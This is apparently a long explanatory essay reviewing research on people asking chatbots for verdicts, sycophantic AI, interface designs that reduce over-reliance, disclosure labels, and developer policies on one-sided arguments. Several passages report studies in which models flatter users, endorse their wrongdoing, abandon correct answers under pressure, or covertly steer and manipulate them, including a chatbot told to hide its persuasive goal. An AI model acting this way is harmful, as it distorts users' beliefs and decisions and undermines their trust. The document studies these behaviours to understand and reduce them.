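The woman could use all four oracle roles in five minutes by asking what her sister's silence means, whether she was wrong, what to do and what to write. She would then have an apology, perhaps a better one than she would have written herself, without having worked out what she thought she was apologising for.

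People consulted oracles, tarot cards and coins long before they had chatbots. Cheng and colleagues argue that the benefit came mostly from working out the question and noticing one's own reaction to the answer. In studies of coin flips, people's feelings about the result reflected what they already preferred. A chatbot's reply leaves less room for this because it is specific, confident and comes with its own interpretation.

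The wording of a request only roughly indicates whether the user or the model is making the judgment. Cheng and colleagues count "Draft an email asking my professor for an extension because I am sick" as ghost-writing, although the student has already decided what to ask for and why. Someone who asks for a neutral list of considerations, meanwhile, may adopt whichever one the model puts first. Oracle use can therefore be harmless, and people can over-rely on a model without it.

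### How much people do this, and how much they think they do

To measure oracle use in private conversations, Cheng and colleagues built a tool that analyses a person's ChatGPT or Claude history and gives the researchers only the resulting labels. They recruited 52 people in the United States who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters. The participants had sent a total of 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. A Gemini model assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to none.

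The share of oracle requests rose steadily over the period, with a correlation of 0.80 between time and the share in each three-month block. The correlation doesn't measure how large the rise was. Requests for interpretations and decisions both became more common, while requests for a range of options became less common.

In two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90% of people's requests about beliefs were for a verdict, compared with about half of their requests about actions. Part of this difference may come from how people ordinarily speak, since few people worried about a text message would ask for "a few ways" to interpret it.

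The donors misjudged their own habits. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the roles they used most, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they ranked requests for decisions fourth, though these were the most common, and deliberation second, though it was second to last. One donor had known that they often asked AI what to think or do, "but not 66% of the time!"

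These results come from a small and unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified, and only 52 of those completed the study. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators and the model agreed on somewhat more than 70% of a test sample. If the model labelled too many messages as oracle requests, the results exaggerate the gap between what donors reported and what they did. The rise over time may partly reflect changes in the chatbots, because people may ask for more verdicts as models get better at giving them.

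### Why people ask a model for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a work or relationship decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought the AI was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages in the first group and 11.1% in the second. Most of the difference came from people in the first group asking the AI to decide for them.

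The same three models wrote the replies in both groups, but for one group the researchers told the models to role-play a person. Participants may therefore have been responding to the style as well as the label. A stranger on a survey site is also a weak stand-in for the people who usually give personal advice. The woman might ask a close friend "was I wrong?" as readily as she would ask a chatbot.

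A model's behaviour can also lead people to make more of these requests. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal topics with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person a model that affirmed their views, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. Cheng and colleagues later analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of these people. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming model, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

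The challenging model had the same effect as the affirming one, so affirmation alone does not seem to explain what drew people in. Both models took a side, which may have led people to treat them as judges. As the weeks passed, people asked the affirming model for more interpretations and the challenging model for more evaluations. Some people who asked for evaluations may have been disputing the model's verdict, since "so was I wrong?" is a natural reply to criticism.

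The difference was only about one message in a hundred, and it came from a secondary analysis of a study designed to test something else. The researchers also used prompts to give the models their styles, so the result may not apply to the milder differences between commercial chatbots.

### Getting one's own view back

Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Such a model gives people better arguments for a view they already hold, whereas ordinary persuasion moves them towards a new one. If the woman says she suspects her sister is overreacting, the model can support her suspicion by saying that deadlines are real, that adults reschedule dinners and that silence is a way of punishing people.

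The usual measures of influence can miss cases where AI makes people more certain of what they already think. The weight of advice, for instance, is undefined when the advice matches the person's first estimate. Researchers therefore measure how certain people become and what they intend to do. Measuring certainty also revealed the problem in Batista and Griffiths' number game. Counterarguing offers little protection, because people seldom look for objections to their own views.

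*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT endorsed all of the user's suspicions and praised their bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

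The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins "unfortunate".

### Certainty and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then measured the effect of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsement felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends in other ways. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in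 someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

Neither a warmer tone nor labeling the advice as human changed these effects on judgment. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which suggests that they mislead by omission, as a one-sided brief does. The woman's account leaves out how her sister saw the evening, and so does the model's answer.

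The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral model. The two teams measured somewhat different outcomes, but this result suggests that the first experiments overstate how much harm sycophancy does compared with an even-handed reply.

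Evidence about certainty is also mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used the sycophantic model were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and no more likely to rate themselves above average. Political opinions may respond more to agreement because people already have a side to defend.

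The clearest effects over three weeks were on how users felt about their relationships with other people. Users of the neutral model felt better understood by people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic model. Users of the sycophantic model were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. This could affect their judgment as well as their happiness, because friends and relatives are most likely to point out what a sycophantic model leaves out.

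### Accuracy and approval

People may not enjoy using the truthful AI they say they want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini three personas through its instructions. The objective persona put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and criticised gently, and the hard-sycophantic one agreed even when the user was wrong. A baseline version had no persona instructions.

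All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The table shows their final accuracy under that pressure. It also shows the results of a test that needs no answer key. Each version read 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides, and the last column gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators of blame.

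| Version | Accurate under pressure | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Sometimes neither side is to blame, so clearing both isn't always a mistake. But the hard-sycophantic persona cleared both sides more than twice as often as the baseline did on the same conflicts, and blameless conflicts can't explain that difference. The woman could run a similar test by opening a new chat and describing the dinner as her sister would. If the model now sides with the sister, its first verdict mostly reflected who was telling the story.

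Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable. In one test, the baseline matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50%.

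People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, but this difference was less certain after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective persona added the most words on average, but their final emails were not measurably better.

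These results show that user ratings are a poor measure of reliability. A developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would have picked one that abandoned correct answers far more easily. The results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective persona's tone more than its disagreement.

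### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own or their actions conflict with their values. For example, the woman might wrongly come to believe that her sister is jealous of her career, adopt the model's view that work comes before family, or send a cold message that she doesn't mean.

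Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A model rated this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of software conversations.

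Distorted beliefs came mostly from the model validating what users already thought, and rarely from outright invention. Distorted value judgments often involved verdicts on other people, such as calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Distorted actions often involved complete scripts, including romantic messages with instructions on when to send them. Users usually asked for these responses and seldom pushed back. Sycophancy and using the model as an oracle therefore reinforce each other, because users ask for verdicts on people when the model's only information is the users' own complaints.

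The researchers found signs of actual harm in a much smaller share of conversations. In about 0.048%, a user appeared to adopt a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to act in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the model came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

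Users' ratings were again an unreliable sign of disempowerment. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when people had acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

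Moderate and severe cases became more common in the conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The labels are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one step of a human's rating on a four-step scale, which is a lenient test. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a verdict later discussed it with a friend.

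### When asking for a verdict is reasonable

Sharma and colleagues stress that letting someone else judge is not inherently a problem, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. Deference is also common between people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, 51% of those who thought they were talking to a human asked for at least one verdict.

Deliberating also has downsides. Someone choosing between two similar flats may lose more from three weeks of worrying than from picking the slightly worse one. One donor to the *LLMs as Oracles* study described getting "decision overwhelm" and wanting something else to take care of it. Another asked AI for decisions during stressful periods and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down. A verdict can also help in the way a coin flip does, when someone is disappointed by it and realises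 they wanted the other option.

This defence is convincing when the person knows they are delegating, can reverse the choice and has given the model the facts that matter. It holds for the flats but not for the sister, whose side the model was never given. It also assumes that people have chosen to delegate. The donors' mistaken reports are evidence against that, because people who think they mostly ask for help with their own reasoning haven't knowingly decided to let a model do it for them.

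After seeing their histories, 25 of the 52 donors said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said more and 4 said less. When asked what they would change, 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI for verdicts, while 7 wanted to use AI more. The tool may have encouraged the wish to rely less on verdicts by describing oracle requests as "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would be proud of. The researchers didn't check whether anyone's habits changed.

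The donors were less divided about how a model should answer personal questions. Only 6 leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance. Developers can train models to tell people what to do less often, but a model that never did so would not suit the 30 donors who wanted this at least as much as help in reaching their own conclusion.

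## Interfaces that keep users thinking

Developers can also change the interface rather than the model's answers. They can ask for the user's own view before showing an answer, put a question or label beside it, or require some action before the user accepts it. Many of these steps are forms of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

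### Rejecting bad advice without rejecting everything

An interface that stops people from following wrong advice may also lead them to reject correct advice. This table illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In the example, an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. People who reject its answer use their own, which is right half the time.

| Screen (all numbers invented) | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Final answers right, out of 100 |
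|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| Stern warning on every answer | 36 | 6 | 65 |
| Likely errors highlighted | 72 | 6 | 83 |

The warning and the highlighting both halve over-reliance, so they would look equally good in a study that counted only the wrong answers people accepted. But the warning also halves the number of right answers people accept, which leaves them with 15 fewer right answers than they would have had without it. A warning that makes people distrust every answer helps only when the AI is wrong often enough. If the AI got 20 of the 100 questions right and people accepted its answers at the same rates, the warning would raise their score from 35 to about 42.

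### Before the answer appears

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential early test of cognitive forcing, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. On the ordinary screens, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The forcing screens made people answer first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showed it only if they clicked a button.

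When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time on the ordinary screens and 48% on the forcing screens. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% on the ordinary screens to 27% on the forcing screens. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing screens restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 56% on the ordinary screens to 57% on the forcing screens. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, these averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People apparently became warier of good suggestions too. The three forcing screens did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over just making them wait.

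On longer tasks, how much people gain from working alone before using AI depends on how much time they have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 people to read documents about industrial pollution in a town and write an essay recommending a decision. Some of the documents were irrelevant or untrustworthy. A GPT-4o chatbot that had all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The table shows the average essay scores, which mostly reflect the number of valid arguments.

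| Chatbot available | 10 minutes to write | 30 minutes to write |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst when they had ten minutes, but did as well as anyone when they had 30. The differences between groups in the 30-minute column could be due to chance, but the overall reversal between the two columns is statistically clear.

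Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than people who worked without it. Zhi and colleagues didn't plant errors in the chatbot's replies, so their experiment can't show whether starting alone helps people reject wrong advice. But the results suggest that someone with an evening to learn about rent control should read first and then ask the model what they have missed, while someone with ten minutes may do better to ask straight away.

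Training can prepare people before they open a chat. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built LLMimic, a game in which people play a language model being trained. Players first predict the next word in a text, then learn to answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally pick which of two acceptable replies a scoring system prefers. A running score shows whether each choice has made them a better model. In the examples about persuasion, players produce messages about losing weight that appeal to credibility and logic, and see how models use emotion and personal details.

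The researchers had 274 Americans either play this game for about 15 minutes or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. A GPT-4o chatbot then tried to get each person to donate to Save the Children, give money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was promoting. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game. If half of a group would otherwise have agreed, about 37% would agree after playing. The result narrowly reached statistical significance.

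Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game seems to have made people more resistant in general. There were some signs of better discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video (an average of $72 versus $62) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). But these groups were small, and participants knew they wouldn't lose real money.

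It is also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but these scores did not explain who resisted persuasion. Fan and colleagues didn't test how long the effect lasts.

### While the answer is on screen

An interface can show users a question instead of a conclusion. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 204 people judged whether arguments about divisive topics were logically valid. An AI system explained the logic to some of them and asked others a question about it. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* shows one of these screens. The argument is that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too.

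In one experiment, people who saw questions from an AI were better at spotting flawed arguments than people who saw explanations or no feedback. But the AI was always correct, so the experiment didn't test questions that lead people to a wrong conclusion. A question can also be persuasive, as in "Who will build flats if owners can't raise the rent?", which contains most of the landlord's case against rent control. Microsoft warns designers that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with real users.

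Experts may already ask themselves the questions an interface shows them. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions to a tool that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work, then interviewed six spine specialists about it. The specialists didn't expect the questions to help them much, because most of the questions covered things they routinely considered or thought unimportant. They saw some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day and for teaching new clinicians how the tool works.

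The most useful questions probably bring out something the tool has overlooked. For instance, the tool lowers its prediction for surgery if the patient has had an earlier operation, but it ignores how long ago that was. A clinician who has to say when the operation was may realise that it was 20 years ago and hardly matters. Writing such questions automatically is harder. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write them, a few mentioned information that wasn't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels.

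Screens can also display uncertainty as a number or in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". Lower reliance is an improvement only if the doubt appears mainly on wrong answers. A line under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes is true, but it doesn't show which replies contain them. One of the ordinary screens in *To Trust or to Think* was more specific, displaying the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure, but people did not perform significantly better with it than with the explanation alone.

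Source links let readers judge the evidence for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes this approach from explanations and confidence scores, which are meant to help people judge the AI. But a link doesn't help a reader who never opens it, and it may make the answer look better supported than it is. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people researched products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those using the AI tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low. When Liao and Sundar offered people an optional button for checking health advice, more than half ignored it.

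Where a link leads also matters. If the landlord's case links to the front page of a long study, a reader who wants to check the 15% fall in supply has to search the whole document. A link that opens at the right sentence lets them check it in a few seconds. They may also notice the next sentence, which could contain the findings that favour tenants.

### Labels that name the machine or its purpose

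Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this information makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group's card had the same label but also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which told it which side to argue for and how to persuade, and told it to keep its goal hidden.

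Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label. The label didn't reduce persuasion even though nearly everyone remembered seeing it. Participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, since at least 98% of each group, including the group without a label, said so afterwards. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label on a written message believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why those labels failed either.

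Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions had a much larger effect. It cut the shift in support to 6.3 points, and people reported arguing back more. They also rated the chatbot as slightly colder and the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier and didn't leave the chat sooner. The experiment can't show whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or discounted everything the chatbot wrote. It also disclosed the purpose and instructions together, so the instruction to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself. Outside an experiment, the disclosure works only if the organisation behind the chatbot is honest about the chatbot's instructions.

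The friends at dinner needed such a card, unlike the rent-control user, who had written the instructions. Chat programs could help readers like these friends by attaching the original request whenever someone copies or shares an answer. Anyone who read the landlord's case could then see that someone had asked for one side.

Labelling a comment as human-written can make readers less careful. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that people should keep doing something because it is traditional. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 3.35 when labelled as human-written. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

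The AI label therefore didn't make people more alert than they were without a label. The human label made them less alert, and they finished the task faster. If labels on AI text become common, readers may assume that unlabelled text has a human author and check it less carefully, including AI text that someone failed to label.

### Before the answer is adopted

People can check an answer only if checking takes less effort than they are willing to make. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to explain why giving people explanations had so often failed to reduce over-reliance. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or solve the problem alone. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will just accept the answer.

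The researchers tested this by asking participants to choose the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small mazes, the highlighting made no difference to over-reliance because people could easily find the exit themselves. On medium mazes, it had no clear effect. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, so people weren't simply rejecting all the AI's answers.

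Across these experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to check. When the AI listed its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people over-relied on it as much as when they saw no explanation. The words described the route exactly, but people had to trace every step on the maze to check them. Other versions were easier to check because the highlighted route stopped or changed colour where it hit a wall.

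When an answer in the maze was wrong, its explanation was visibly broken, so looking at the route helped. A written argument for a wrong answer rarely looks broken, which may be why the explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested didn't improve people's decisions. Those explanations gave people more to read without making errors easier to see.

A chat window could imitate the highlighted route by showing each claim beside the sentence it came from and marking any mismatch. This would expose a misquoted figure in the landlord's case but not a finding the case left out, because there would be no claim to check. To notice the missing finding, the reader needs the rest of the study or an argument from the other side, which an opposing persona might supply.

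More recent experiments have applied forcing steps to the longer texts that language models write. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI provided a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

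People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if question. They were also the least likely to reject sound work, though those differences could have been due to chance. Neither step added noticeable workload. However, neither reduced over-reliance significantly more than clicking "Proceed" did, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, feedback was less accurate after the assumptions step than in the control group. The experiment is weak evidence that either step helps.

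A well-timed warning may do more than a compulsory exercise. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which an animated dog monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user about manipulation. It looks for five patterns, including flattery and favouring particular brands. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them at certain points. Some people learned about the patterns beforehand, some got warnings as the patterns appeared, and a control group got no help. Half of those who had the tool also had to write a response to its prompts.

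Without help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to respond in writing, the figure was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the other two. Learning about the patterns in advance had no significant effect. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the written responses or the advance briefing. The figures also cover only recommendations that involved manipulation, so it is unclear whether the warnings discouraged people from following good advice.

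The warnings worked even though most people didn't learn to recognise manipulation. When invited to flag manipulative messages, 80% of participants flagged none. People flagged only 4% of the flattering messages but followed the recommendations in 77% of the cases with flattery. The warnings may have made them hesitate without teaching them what was wrong. That hesitation is useful while the tool is running, but it may not help much when people use a chatbot without it.

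### Do people tolerate friction, and does it help everyone?

Users often dislike being slowed down. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* found the forcing screens more complex than the ordinary ones, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the screens they liked and trusted least. Users can also misjudge what helps them. In the experiment with writing plans, people rated the what-if question as more helpful than the search for assumptions, but those who answered the what-if question missed more errors.

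Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) sensibly argue in *Position* that AI tools for public debate should make information easier to reach but shouldn't try to speed up the work of weighing it. A chat program would then take the reader straight to the relevant sentence in a study, but leave them to decide whether it matters more than the tenants' security. Some of the effective measures demand little extra work. The highlighted route made checking easier, and the dog's warnings worked without a writing exercise.

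People may also stop noticing a measure after seeing it many times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though more slowly if their appearance varied. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that disclosures of a chatbot's purpose could lose their effect in the same way. Their participants saw the disclosure for one conversation, and the people who played LLMimic faced a persuasive chatbot soon afterwards, so neither experiment tested the effects of months of use.

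One response is to interrupt people less often. *To Trust or to Think* proposes saving the strongest measures for decisions they are likely to improve. For example, a chatbot might ask for the user's own view before drafting a resignation letter, but not before recommending a film. Knowing when to step in is difficult, because a program that could reliably detect wrong answers could correct them instead.

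Forcing may mostly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, it cut agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% among people who scored high on this trait. Among low scorers, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been due to chance. But the share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, 21 percentage points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers. The gap was clearer on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Correct answers on that task rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers.

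Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures failed most markedly among people who least like effortful thinking. Differences in available time can create a similar inequality, since participants in Zhi and colleagues' study benefited from starting without AI only when they had half an hour.

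Making answers easier to check may be fairer than making people think harder. In an exploratory analysis by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the highlighted route on medium-difficulty mazes seemed to be more helpful to people who enjoyed effortful thinking less.

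## How the model itself can present a viewpoint

Developers can train the model to write the landlord's case differently, as well as adding labels and links around it. The reply can include a note that it argues one side, state a disputed forecast as a fact or as a guess, and end with the best objection. If the user then asks a serious question, the model can drop the landlord's voice, and it can give its own verdict or leave that to the user. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that cover most of these choices.

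### What the developers ask for

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranked instructions. Some of its rules are fixed, but many are defaults that users, or developers building products on the model, can override.

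The table compares Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) with the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither entry mentions a change to the rules on one-sided arguments.

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
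|---|---|---|
| Persuasive writing | Doesn't count as lying. Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. | The model should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked. |
| Role-play | Doesn't count as lying if the user set it up. | The model should play along without imposing an objective point of view. |
| Contested questions | Balanced information, and usually no unprompted opinions on hot-button issues. Plain answers where the evidence is clear. | Context without a stance on most moral questions. Clear answers on facts and fundamental rights. |
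| Honesty | Claude should basically never lie or create false impressions. | No lies or misleading omissions by default, but explicit instructions can override this. |
| Autonomy | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own. |

Both companies therefore allow the landlord's case. OpenAI gives a similar example, a request to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. It approves a reply that gives only the argument, with no note or objection, and counts a refusal that lists the drawbacks of height limits as a violation.

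However, when a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved reply opens with the fact that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. These examples provide context where readers need it least. Almost anyone who reads a defence of Stalin already knows the case against him, but someone new to housing policy may not know what a landlord would leave out.

OpenAI tells models not to withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A good one-sided brief does withhold such information, but the user's explicit request for one side resolves the conflict. OpenAI also allows a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. A user who asks for a landlord's case still expects real figures, so the sensible reading is that the model may leave out the tenants' gains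 but may not make up a study.

The rules protect users less when someone else wrote the instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. A landlords' association could give its own chatbot a similar instruction.

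Anthropic's exemption for performative assertions is narrower, since both parties must know that the words don't express the speaker's own view. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows a strict code against lying, makes a similar exception for someone explicitly playing devil's advocate. OpenAI does limit the practice in ChatGPT itself, where outside developers' customisations must not undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Its usage policies also forbid some forms of deception. But people use many chatbots outside ChatGPT, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence.

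### Confidence, roles and verdicts

A model can argue forcefully for a conclusion without overstating the facts behind it. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

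The ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, but some invented scores show how it could. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and −4 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. The average scores are:

confident answer = 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4

hedged answer = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

A confident answer scores better when the model's probability of being right is above 5/6, or about 83%. The model should hedge between 50% and 83% and give no answer below 50%. If a confident mistake would be much more harmful and scores −16, the model should hedge until it is about 94% sure. A model that always hedges loses points on the answers it knows well, and users can't tell which of its doubts to take seriously.

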